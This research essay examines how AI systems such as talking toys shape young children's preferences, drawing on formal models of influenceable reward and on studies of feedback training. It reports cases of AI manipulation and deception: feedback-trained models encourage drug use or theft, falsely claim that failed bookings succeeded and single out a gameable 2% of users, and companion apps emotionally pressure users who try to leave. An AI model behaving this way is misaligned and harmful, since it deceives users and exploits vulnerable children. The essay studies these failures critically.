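# Aligning AI to Young Children and Other Users Whose Preferences the AI Is Shaping

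## Why young children are a hard case for AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Much of it assumes that a user already wants something, and asks how a system can find out what that is and help bring it about. This assumption fits young children (about two to seven years old) poorly, because their wants and values are still forming, and an AI system that talks with them every day helps shape them.

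When a four-year-old says goodnight to a talking toy, the toy can say goodnight back or ask the child to stay. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a toy robot called Miko to a US Senate committee hearing in January 2026 and objected to its tendency to tell children things like "please don't go!" and "take me with you." If the four-year-old stays, the toy has in one sense given the child what the child by then wanted, but the child wanted to stay because the toy asked.

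### What alignment to a user's preferences assumes

A preference is a disposition to want or choose one thing over another, whether or not the person has reflected on it. On the standard view, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out in order to criticise, a system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can. The system has to infer those preferences from something, and the usual evidence is what the person chooses. Economists call preferences inferred in this way "revealed". A common model in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability that a person picks option $c$ depend on how much the person can expect to get out of it:

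$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $U$ measures how much the person values an outcome, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect consistency. The system infers $U$ from the choices, but the formula has no term for where $U$ came from. If a child stays ten more minutes, that is evidence that the child values long evenings with the toy. The system cannot tell from this evidence alone whether it satisfied an existing want or created a new one.

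This way of serving a user rests on three assumptions. The first is that the user's preferences exist before the system acts. The second is that the user can report them or reveal them by choosing. The third, which usually goes unstated, is that the user can object to bad treatment, by complaining or switching the product off, so that mistakes come to light.

A four-year-old who has owned a talking toy for a week probably has no settled preference about how long to talk to it at bedtime. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that alignment research should study how preferences develop. It collects evidence from psychology that choosing something can make a person like it more, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. That research is not specifically about young children, but most of a four-year-old's preferences about a new kind of toy can fairly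 be called weak or uncertain. Some of the preferences the system is supposed to satisfy will therefore form during the conversation.

A child can say "I want to stay" and mean it, but it is less clear what the words reveal about the child's preferences. Even adults' answers depend on how a question is put. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A tired child who has just heard a friend plead for company may be responding to the plea. The child's choices are no better a guide. A low $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model accounts for impulsive behaviour as random noise, but "please don't go" pushes the child in the same direction every night. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a similar objection about adults, whose departures from their own best choices are systematic and so do not cancel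 out.

Objecting is the hardest part for the child, who would have to see the toy's plea as something the toy is doing to him or her. A carer (a parent or another responsible adult) can take the toy back to the shop, but may well be in another room. In a US survey, Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) found that most parents did not want AI toys to act as their children's friends, though nearly one in five did. But carers cannot object to conversations they never hear, and a child who enjoys a conversation has no reason to mention it.

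### Beliefs, wants and the ability to weigh them

A value is something a person considers worth wanting and can use to judge their own preferences. An adult who wants to keep scrolling but thinks it a waste of an evening has a preference that conflicts with a value. Kanwal and Tran treat values as the most abstract of four layers of preference, above short-term wants, practical goals, and the long-term commitments that make up a person's identity. Distinguishing values from preferences is useful when considering children, because a young child has many preferences but far fewer settled values to check them against.

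Preference shaping is any change in what a person wants that would not have happened without the system, whether or not anyone intended it. The term is deliberately broad and does not by itself imply criticism. It covers both the toy that pleads at bedtime and the toy that answers a question about dinosaurs so well that the child wants to know more.

The bedtime plea could change three different things in the child. It could change a belief: the child may come to think that the toy will be lonely in the dark. It could change a want, so that the child would rather talk than sleep, and after some weeks would rather have the toy at bedtime than a parent's story. And it could change the child's ability to weigh one want against another. A child who meets a plea at every attempt to end a conversation, and gives in, gets little practice at stopping when he or she has decided to stop. (A child who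 holds out gets a good deal of practice, so the effect need not run one way.)

These changes need different remedies. A parent can correct the belief by explaining that the toy has no feelings. The want may remain even after the belief is gone, much as a person can go on liking a brand after learning how its advertising works. Harm to the child's ability to weigh wants would be the most serious, since the child will later need it to correct the other changes.

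### What young children can notice and resist

The clearest evidence of the age at which children recognise an attempt to persuade comes from research on advertising. Researchers distinguish selling intent (the advertiser wants people to buy the product) from persuasive intent (the advertiser wants to change what people think or feel about it). *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022) reviews 38 articles on the subject. In one of them, Carter and colleagues (2011) tested 594 Australian children aged 4 to 12 using a McDonald's television advert. Older children understood both intents better than younger ones, and selling intent was easier to grasp. Only 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds understood the persuasive intent.

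Other papers give a similar picture but disagree somewhat about the age at which children understand persuasive intent. *Promoting Fruit and Vegetable Consumption for Childhood Obesity Prevention* puts it at around 12, while *It’s Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* cites interview research in which children aged 9 to 11 recognised persuasion in digital marketing. *Digital food advertising exposure and perceptions among school-age children*, which used interviews in Kazakhstan, found that every participant aged 7 to 10 thought the adverts entertaining, and that only a few remarked that the makers "want us to buy things". None of these findings suggests that a typical four-year-old understands persuasive intent. The plea at bedtime is also harder to see through than an advert, because it asks for no money and works on the child's feelings.

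Understanding that an advert is meant to persuade gives children little protection against it. Packer and colleagues pooled nine experiments and found that adverts for unhealthy products improved children's and teenagers' attitudes to the brand or product. Their wider review found that a better understanding of advertising did not protect against this. *Strengthening Children’s Advertising Defenses* offers one explanation, which is that children who have the relevant knowledge often fail to recall it when they need it because modern advertising appeals to emotion. In a model from research on food marketing, resisting persuasion requires a person to notice the attempt, understand its purpose, be able to resist and want to resist. Even a child who met the first three conditions would have little motive to resist a talking toy they saw as a friend.

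Applying these results to toys is an extrapolation, because an advert is short and cannot respond to the child. Klein reports that AI toys may remember past conversations and tell children that they "love" them, so a child is probably less able to resist a toy's influence than the advertising studies suggest.

It is less well established whether young children believe that a talking toy is alive. Psychologists call the tendency to ascribe life and feelings to objects animism. Michael Robb, head of research at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told Klein that young children are more given to magical thinking and may not understand that a toy which talks and moves is "not actually sentient". Spichak's *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* reports a similar worry from Emily Goodacre, a developmental psychologist at the University of Cambridge. Both are informed judgements,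 but neither gives an age at which the confusion ends. Animism is also not a fault in itself. A four-year-old who tucks in a teddy bear treats it as if it had feelings too, but the bear, unlike a talking toy, never asks the child for anything. Strict accuracy can also interrupt pretend play. When a child in Goodacre's study told a toy that it was time to sleep, the toy ended the game by replying that it did not sleep.

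Self-control develops slowly. *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* summarises research finding that children are more impulsive than adults, respond more strongly to rewards and have less executive control, the capacity to hold back an impulse and keep to a plan. Packer and colleagues note that reasoning abilities are still incomplete at 16 and that other faculties involved in decisions keep developing into adulthood. A four-year-old is near the beginning of that process. It is harder to say when the ability to reflect on one's own wants develops. It must depend partly on self-control, since a child has to hold off pursuing something long enough to ask whether it is worth having, and the child also needs some values to answer with.

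### The systems that young children use

A child-facing system is an AI product that young children use directly. According to Brookings' *AI and toddlers*, the AI now reaching babies and toddlers includes machine-made "slop" on video platforms and toys that use generative AI to speak. Voice assistants, chatbots and video recommenders are other examples. In THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% of surveyed US parents with children aged 8 or younger said their child had used AI for school-related learning.

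AI toys, which use a language model to hold open-ended conversations, are the newest of these products and the ones aimed most directly at this age group. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) advised against buying them for the 2026 holidays. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 US parents of children up to age 8 in December 2025 and found that 15% had already bought one. BSI (2026), the UK's national standards body, found that half of children up to 16 had received an AI toy or an AI learning device, but this much higher British figure includes older children and learning devices.

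Global sales figures for AI toys may be unreliable. Spichak gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold in 2025, 10 million of them educational, and links it to SNS Insider, a market-research vendor. But SNS Insider's page, *Smart AI Toy Market Size & Trends*, lists 22 million units for entertainment and a separate 10 million for education. Its total includes robots and coding kits, and the page gives no method. Global Info Research's *Global AI Interactive Toys Market 2026* (2026) puts 2025 production at 34.36 million units and the market at $2.8 billion, less than a sixth of SNS Insider's $18.5 billion. The two vendors are almost certainly counting different things.

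Figures for a single shop or product are narrower but more credible. Shoppers on the Chinese retail site JD.com bought nearly 7 million AI toys in 2025, for about 700 million yuan, according to Asia News Network's *Consumers warming to ’emotional’ AI toys* (2026). That is roughly 100 yuan ($14) a toy, and the total includes companions for adults and the elderly. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that the start-up Haivivi had sold more than 250,000 BubblePals, pendants through which children talk with cartoon characters. It adds that early users of AI toys tend to lose interest once the novelty wears off, so sales overstate use. It is safe to conclude that millions of AI toys are in homes and that nobody has published a reliable count of how many belong to young children.

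### A difference of degree

Using AI changes adults' preferences too. Kanwal and Tran give the example of YouTube recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, and they cite adults who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists and romantic partners. Asia News Network describes a 27-year-old, Nancy Liu, who puts an AI companion beside her pillow every night. "It feels like something is waiting for me," she said. Her evenings are similar to the four-year-old's, but Liu can explain what the device does for her, compare her life now with her life before it, and get rid of it if she comes to dislike its effect. The four-year-old can do a little of each, a twelve-year-old can do more, and the advertising research suggests that a sixteen-year-old still falls short of an adult. The three assumptions about users don't begin to hold at any particular age, and they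 hold only roughly for adults.

A system need not leave a child's preferences alone. Parents constantly shape what their children want, and most people would think less of a parent who did not try. Kanwal and Tran credit Aristotle with the idea that moral education should train desire through habit, and observe that institutions openly take responsibility for developing fairness, tolerance and self-regulation in the young. They also note that feminist and critical race scholars have shown how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. Upbringing shows that shaping preferences can be good for a child, but not that anyone in a position to shape them is entitled to do so.

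The toy has no neutral option either. If it says goodnight, it helps teach the child that conversations end and that friends let each other go, which is also an influence, though one most parents would welcome. A parent who insists on bedtime overrides what the child wants at that moment, but the parent knows the child, is responsible for the child's welfare and will still be there in ten years. The company behind the toy may simply earn more from longer conversations. Aligning a system with young children requires deciding which influences on their wants it may exert, and by what standard to judge those influences.

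There are four competing views of what the system should do. The first is that it should satisfy the child's current preferences at each stage, as they change. The second is that it may influence the child in ways the child would approve of once grown. The third is that it should above all keep the child's future open, by not settling any important choice before the child is able to make it. The fourth is that it should promote the child's good rather than satisfy the child's preferences, under the authority of the parents.

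## Satisfying the child's preferences as they change

The simplest of the four views is that the system should give the child what the child wants, even as those wants change. If a three-year-old asks for stories about diggers, the system tells stories about diggers. If the child prefers horses a year later, it tells stories about horses instead.

### The case for following the child's wants

Satisfying a child's preferences as they change is appealing partly because it respects the child. A system that does this gives the child's wants weight because they are the child's. Adults overrule young children all day, sometimes for the child's sake and often for their own convenience. When a child asks for the same story a fifth time, the child's reason for wanting it is usually no worse than the adult's reason for refusing.

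On this view, the company that makes the system also doesn't have to decide what a good childhood is. Families disagree about religion, competition and how much of the day children should spend playing, and few parents would want a toy manufacturer to settle these matters for them. On the rival views, somebody has to judge which of the child's wants deserve satisfying.

The practical advantage is that developers can measure what users like. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how a team at Meta trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on its messages. Their argument, which is close to the view discussed here, is that the paid annotators who normally rate a model's answers follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities.

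Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Forecasts from a model trained to predict hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with how ten versions of the chatbot fared with real users. Whether a conversation was good for a person probably can't be measured nearly as precisely.

All of this works best when the system responds to the child's wants and has no hand in changing them.

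### When the system can alter the preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens to preference satisfaction when the system's own actions affect what the user wants. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model consists of the situations the world can be in (states), the things the agent can do (actions), a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

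Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds one ingredient, the user's preference state $\theta$, and lets the agent's actions change it:

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle \qquad \text{with} \qquad T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of preference states the user could come to be in. $T$ gives the chance of each next state of the world and of the user, given the present ones and what the agent does. Each preference state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so one and the same action can earn different scores depending on which version of the user is judging it. (Carroll and colleagues say "cognitive state", because beliefs and moods affect the scores too.)

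In an ordinary decision process the best policy is clear, but in a DR-MDP each version of the user may prefer a different one. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every version. Somebody then has to decide whose scores count.

In the bedtime example, the toy can either let the child go each evening or plead with the child to stay. The child is either ordinary (N) or attached (A), and scores the day according to that state. The numbers below are invented, and no real child changes overnight, but the example has the same structure as one from Carroll and colleagues, in which a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

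| | Let go | Hold on |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an ordinary child (N) | 5 | −10 |
| Score from an attached child (A) | 0 | 10 |
| Child's state the next day | N | A |

The ordinary child does best if the toy lets go every night, and the attached child does best if it holds on every night, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. The natural way to satisfy preferences as they change is to score each day by the preferences the child has on that day, and add up the days. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. For a child who starts out ordinary, the totals over $H$ days are:

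$$\text{always let go: } 5H \qquad\qquad \text{always hold on: } -10 + 10(H-1) = 10H - 20$$

Over three days, letting go scores higher, 15 to 10. Over four days, the two policies tie at 20. Over five days, holding on scores higher, 30 to 25, and its lead grows by 5 with each further day. A toy that plans a week ahead will therefore make the child unhappy for one evening so that the child becomes easier to please, even if nobody at the company intended this.

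The first evening of pleading scores −10, which is 20 points less than an attached child would have given, and each day of attachment brings in 5 points more than letting go would have. Pleading therefore breaks even at four days. If the attached child enjoyed the evenings only slightly more than the ordinary child enjoyed being let go, at 6 points instead of 10, the shortfall would be 16 and the gain 1 a day, so pleading would still score higher in total, but only from the seventeenth day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a user with two preference states and a change that cannot be undone. If the user's long-run average score is higher after the change than it could be without it, real-time reward will favour causing the change once the horizon is long enough.

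A committed defender of preference satisfaction could accept this, because the attached child enjoys the evenings more than the ordinary child enjoyed going to sleep. Carroll and colleagues discuss this reply and find two contested assumptions in it: that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the value of its days, and that points from different selves are comparable, so that 10 from the attached child is worth twice as much as 5 from the ordinary one. The defender would also have to give up the argument from respect, since the toy overrides the ordinary child on the first evening, and that child did not want it to hold on.

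Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the child's attachment as another fact about the world and keeping a single reward function either means choosing real-time reward without arguing for it or leaves the choice as open as before.

### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven other objectives. The table shows how all eight apply to the bedtime example, for plans of two days or more. Letting the child go counts as the toy's inaction.

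| Objective | Preferences that score each day | Toy's best policy if the child starts ordinary | Toy's best policy if the child starts attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the child has that day | Let go for plans under 4 days, tie at 4, hold on from 5 | Hold on |
| Final reward | Those the child ends up with | Hold on | Hold on |
| Initial reward | Those the child started with | Let go | Hold on |
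| Natural shifts reward | Those the child would have had that day under inaction | Let go | Hold on the first night, then let go |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the child has that day, but the toy may not alter their course | Let go | Let go |
| Myopic reward | Those the child has that day, with no thought for later days | Let go | Hold on |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | Let go if the designer picks N, hold on if A | The same |
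| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may do worse than under inaction | Let go | Let go |

Final reward is the worst of these for an ordinary child. Even when the AI plans only one day ahead, holding on scores higher, by 10 to 5, because the plea makes the child attached and the child then approves of the plea. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. That gives the model an incentive to flatter them or put on a show of authority. Carroll and colleagues classify recommender systems that learn from clicks under real-time reward.

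Initial reward protects the ordinary child. But if the child was already attached when the toy recorded his or her preferences, the toy will hold on to the child every night from then on. If a week at a grandparent's house breaks the attachment, the toy's best policy is to restore it. Initial reward can also cause people to lose the preferences it serves. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet although it would not make him happy. An assistant that satisfies this desire turns him into a poet who hates being one.

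Holding users to their earlier preferences is a particularly poor idea when they are young children. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model assistants that keep a running estimate of each user's values and draw the user towards it. At every step, the estimate closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between itself and the user's actual values. If those values move at a steady pace, the estimate settles $1/\lambda$ steps behind them, so an assistant that closes a tenth of the gap each week will be serving the values the user held ten weeks earlier. An adult might never notice this lag, but a young child can take up and abandon a passion in that time. The model uses simulated users and no data on children, and it assumes that the assistant pulls users towards its estimate. The lag does not depend on that assumption and would affect any system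 that averages over past behaviour in this way.

A myopic toy, which considers only tonight, lets the ordinary child go but holds on to an attached child every night, because that is what the attached child wants that night. More oddly, a toy that maximizes natural shifts reward holds on to the attached child for one night and then stops, because from the second day the reward is based on the preferences of the ordinary child who would have existed if the toy had let go.

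Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among these, the system chooses one that cannot be made better for any version without making it worse for another. One night of holding on leaves the ordinary child 15 points worse off, with 5 forgone and 10 lost, so the only policy that qualifies is to let go every night. This is a good answer here, but the rule will permit very little. A designer might prefer to blend the objectives, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew does by giving weights to a person's past, present and future selves, but would then have to choose the weights.

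Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. According to Carroll and colleagues, a longer horizon has three effects, which partly oppose one another. It lets the system learn more kinds of influence. If a child became attached to a toy only after a week of pleading, a toy trained on single evenings could never learn that pleading works. A longer horizon also gives the later gains from influence time to make up for the early losses, as happens on the fifth day of the example.

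But a longer horizon can also reveal harms. Clickbait raises clicks at first but erodes trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. If parents tended to shut a pleading toy in a cupboard after two weeks, a toy with a long enough horizon would learn not to plead. It would still learn nothing from a harm that never affects its score, such as the child getting less practice at ending conversations.

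### What models learn from approval and engagement

These results describe an ideal optimiser, and real training might never find such strategies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports a test of whether it does. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle with more users until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, help with bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

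Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, and the rest reacted sensibly. The model learned to recognise the 2% and encouraged only them, while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

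The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also used a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training set. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

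The study's obvious weakness is that it involved no real people. The researchers also chose situations where they expected trouble, and they call one of the four set-ups unrealistic. They reply that the 2% result requires only a few users who reward the wrong things. Young children using a product made for all ages could easily be such a minority. They may reward an AI's plea with delight, and the AI can often identify a four-year-old from a sentence or two.

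Han and colleagues studied real users and found a milder effect. They trained three versions of a Meta chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and each answered at least a million user prompts. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the most aggressive version 28% more, though even that was only about 13 hearts per 10,000 prompts. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, which make up much of what an AI toy offers.

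The model also learned a trick, but it was the opposite of the bedtime plea. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. A user who typed gibberish received one farewell after another. Training on approval taught the model whatever happened to go with approval among Meta's users, which in this case was ending the conversation. That was lucky, and a company that rewarded minutes of conversation would have no reason to expect the same result.

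*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of five major companion apps for adults, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One companion replied, "I exist solely for you, remember?" The tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), where many participants were heavy users, conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. They also ran longer after the chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient. The chat-log findings are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may prompt such messages, but rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations would reinforce whatever accompanies them.

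None of this shows that the apps learned to plead through training. A company can simply instruct an app to play a clingy character, and *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that platforms rarely disclose what they reward. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) points out that pressure from on-screen characters, a familiar device in children's apps, is older than generative AI.

Han and colleagues counted the hearts users sent but did not examine whether users' wants had changed, and a user may send more hearts because a cheerful chatbot is nicer to talk to. Models can change adults' minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic facts, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Together, the studies make it likely that a system trained on approval or engagement will learn to influence users wherever that increases approval or engagement.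 None of them tested how far such a system would alter what a young child wants.

### The same numbers for a good teacher

Suppose the scores in the example come from a classroom. A child who prefers blocks rates a day of being left alone 5 and a day of being coaxed towards a book −10. Coaxing turns the child into a reader, who rates a day with a book 10 and a day of being left alone 0. The numbers are unchanged, so all eight objectives lead to the same results as before. Under real-time reward, coaxing is the better choice in any plan of five days or more, and most parents would be pleased. But ParetoUD, which ruled out the toy's pleading, also rules out the teacher ever introducing the book.

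Carroll and colleagues make this point by comparing Bob with a woman called Diana. An AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa when she is tired. She resents the nudge at first but is glad of it once she has been exercising. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, but most people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might well want it to nudge Diana. No general objective defined on these quantities can therefore give the intuitively right answer in both cases, because telling them apart requires information that the model leaves out.

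One could reply that the model should include that information. The child who has learned to read can choose among books, put one down and learn things the teacher never mentioned, while the attached child has gained nothing comparable. The teacher could also tell the parents exactly what she was doing and why. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish such cases. But they doubt that designers could get everything relevant from users as scores, and they expect real systems to learn much the same scores in situations that call for opposite treatment.

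They also suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences, so that users could say which kinds of influence they welcome. This would help an adult, who can sincerely ask an app to nag them about exercise. A four-year-old has few views on how to be influenced, and the toy could change those views too. So preference satisfaction does need some theory of the good, or at least of legitimate influence, to distinguish the teacher's influence from the toy's.

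### What counts as doing nothing

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. Carroll and colleagues also use this baseline to define influence, saying that a policy influences the user if the probable course of the user's preferences differs from what it would be under inaction.

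ParetoUD protects whatever behaviour the designer labels inaction, which in the bedtime example was letting go. Suppose instead that the toy has been pleading for months and its maker treats holding on, the current behaviour, as the default. ParetoUD then forbids the toy to let the child go for even one night. The ordinary child would gain 15 points from being let go, but the attached child would lose 10, and one objection is enough to rule it out.

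For a young child, there is no obviously correct label. The toy might be switched off, on but silent, or still in the shop. Without it, the child might spend the half-hour before sleep listening to a parent's story, watching television or quarrelling with a brother, and each of these would also shape what the child comes to want. An adult's established tastes can roughly indicate how things would have gone, but a four-year-old has few established tastes.

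Researchers could give the toy to some families at random and compare the children a year later. This would measure the average difference between having the toy and whatever the other families did instead, which would vary from home to home. It would not show how any particular child would have turned out. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise designers to be more cautious about influence in settings where it is harder to define.

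Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with culture and a person's stage of development. They warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path already reflects harm such as addiction or discrimination. For an educational system, they suggest comparison with a human tutor. The equivalent for a bedtime toy might be a sensible babysitter. By that standard, a toy that says goodnight has no influence on the child and one that pleads every night has a good deal, which seems right. But choosing a sensible babysitter as the standard requires deciding how adults should treat children at bedtime, and preference satisfaction was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

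### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran regard preference change as natural and unavoidable, and object that a system following a rule like ParetoUD will often do nothing. Under their own proposal, Constructive Alignment, the system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five constraints. Some of these constraints would help a young child much more than others.

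The first constraint, inner coherence, limits how much conflict the system may cause between a person's layers of preference. A toy could easily meet it, since a young child has few settled values that a want could conflict with. Reflective endorsement requires that the person not reject what happened, judging by the preferences they hold at the end of the period. It has the same weakness as final reward, because the attached child is content with the pleading.

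Epistemic integrity is more useful. It forbids the system from acting in ways that are expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This rules out a plea that works by convincing the child that the toy will be lonely in the dark, but not a plea that the child knows is pretence and gives in to anyway. Empowerment under uncertainty requires designers to preserve a person's future options when the system is unsure what the person wants. The system should nearly always be unsure what a four-year-old wants, so this constraint would apply almost all the time. Yet it is the only one of the five that Kanwal and Tran do not express as an inequality.

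The remaining constraint, bounded influence, gives the system a budget. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $\pi_0$ the baseline policy, and $d$ a measure of distance between preference states. The influence at time $t$ is the distance between the preferences to be expected under each policy:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The system must keep within two limits:

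$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

$B$ is the total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ is the most the system may use at any one time. In the bedtime example, suppose the distance between an ordinary child and an attached child is 1, and the baseline is letting go. If the toy holds on for thirty days, the child is attached from the second day onwards, so the toy uses 29 units. A budget of 10 would allow ten days of attachment.

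Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls how far the child may be from the baseline on any given day. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.5, the child's expected shift could never go more than halfway to attachment, however gradual it was. To control speed, the limit would have to apply to the increase in $\Delta_\theta$ from one day to the next.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they do not specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance, conflict, regret or factual error, how large the budget and the other tolerances should be, or which baseline to use. They call these modelling decisions that reflect both evidence and moral commitments. In a system for children, these decisions would settle most of the cases that matter. The distance measure also does not capture the direction of change, so a toy that awakens an interest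 in dinosaurs uses some of its budget just as a pleading toy does, and only the other constraints could distinguish the two.

Using expected preferences also creates a risk, because an average can hide a large effect on a few children. Suppose a developer estimates expected preferences across all the children who own a toy, and the toy makes two in every hundred fully attached to it while letting the others go. The average distance from the baseline is then 0.02 a day, or about 0.6 over the month, well within a budget of 10. Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user feedback can learn to single out a minority of 2% of users.

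## Relying on later endorsement, and the problem of adaptive preferences

A teacher who coaxes a reluctant child to read can say that the child will one day be glad of it, and parents say much the same about brushing teeth and practising the piano. The second view of how to serve a young child turns this defence into the rule that a system may shape what a child wants if the person the child becomes would approve. Later endorsement is a person's approval of an influence that has already changed them.

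Under this rule, designers don't have to describe a good childhood, because the grown child judges the influence. The rule may also distinguish the teacher from the pleading toy, which the scores in the bedtime example could not do. But the final-reward objective, which judges an influence by the preferences the child ends up with, is a crude form of later endorsement, and it favoured pleading. A better form has to avoid that result.

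### The "as judged by themselves" test

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option, as when a cafeteria puts the salad within easiest reach. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017), Sunstein explains that the goal is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect way to tell whether a nudge has served it.

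Often the test is easy to apply, as with two characters Sunstein invented, Luke and Ted. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so his doctor sends him reminders, and he is glad to get them. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after the government puts graphic images on cigarette packets. In both cases the nudge serves a preference the person already had. Problems like Ted's are common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70% said they did.

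Mary's case is harder. An automatic rule enrols her in a cheap health plan with modest cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the rule had enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that one just as much. She had no preference until enrolment created one. Sunstein accepts that the test cannot show which outcome is better. That has to be judged by looking directly at Mary's welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves.

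A four-year-old resembles Mary far more often than Luke. Suppose one talking toy encourages a child to build things alone, and another encourages the same child to make up plays with friends. Either toy could help the child become an adult who is glad of its influence, so the test would permit both and give the designer no reason to prefer one.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, reads the test as a hypothetical one about what people would say after the nudge if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no biases. Pettigrew adds that they should consider the nudge as well as the choice, because someone can be glad of a decision and still resent having been steered into it. This makes the test more demanding than final reward. A woman of thirty might remember her talking toy fondly but still object on learning that it had pleaded with her at bedtime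 because longer conversations earned the company more money.

### When an influence produces its own approval

These ideal conditions remove ignorance and bias but don't change the person's values, which the influence may have created. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer for life-changing experiences, since people might be happy with their choice either way. Pettigrew, discussing an earlier version of their argument, imagines someone who prefers to remain child-free until the government nudges them into adopting a child. The new parent comes to love the child and prefer parenthood, and so is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, although it led the person towards a goal they did not have beforehand.

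Pettigrew's (2021) *Autonomy for Changing Selves* gives a harsher version of the case, in which the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and afterwards reveals everything. The parent is still glad, because raising this child now matters more than anything else. Full information cannot correct the parent's verdict, since the parent's love does not rest on a mistake. Asking which preferences the parent would prefer to have doesn't help either, because those higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones.

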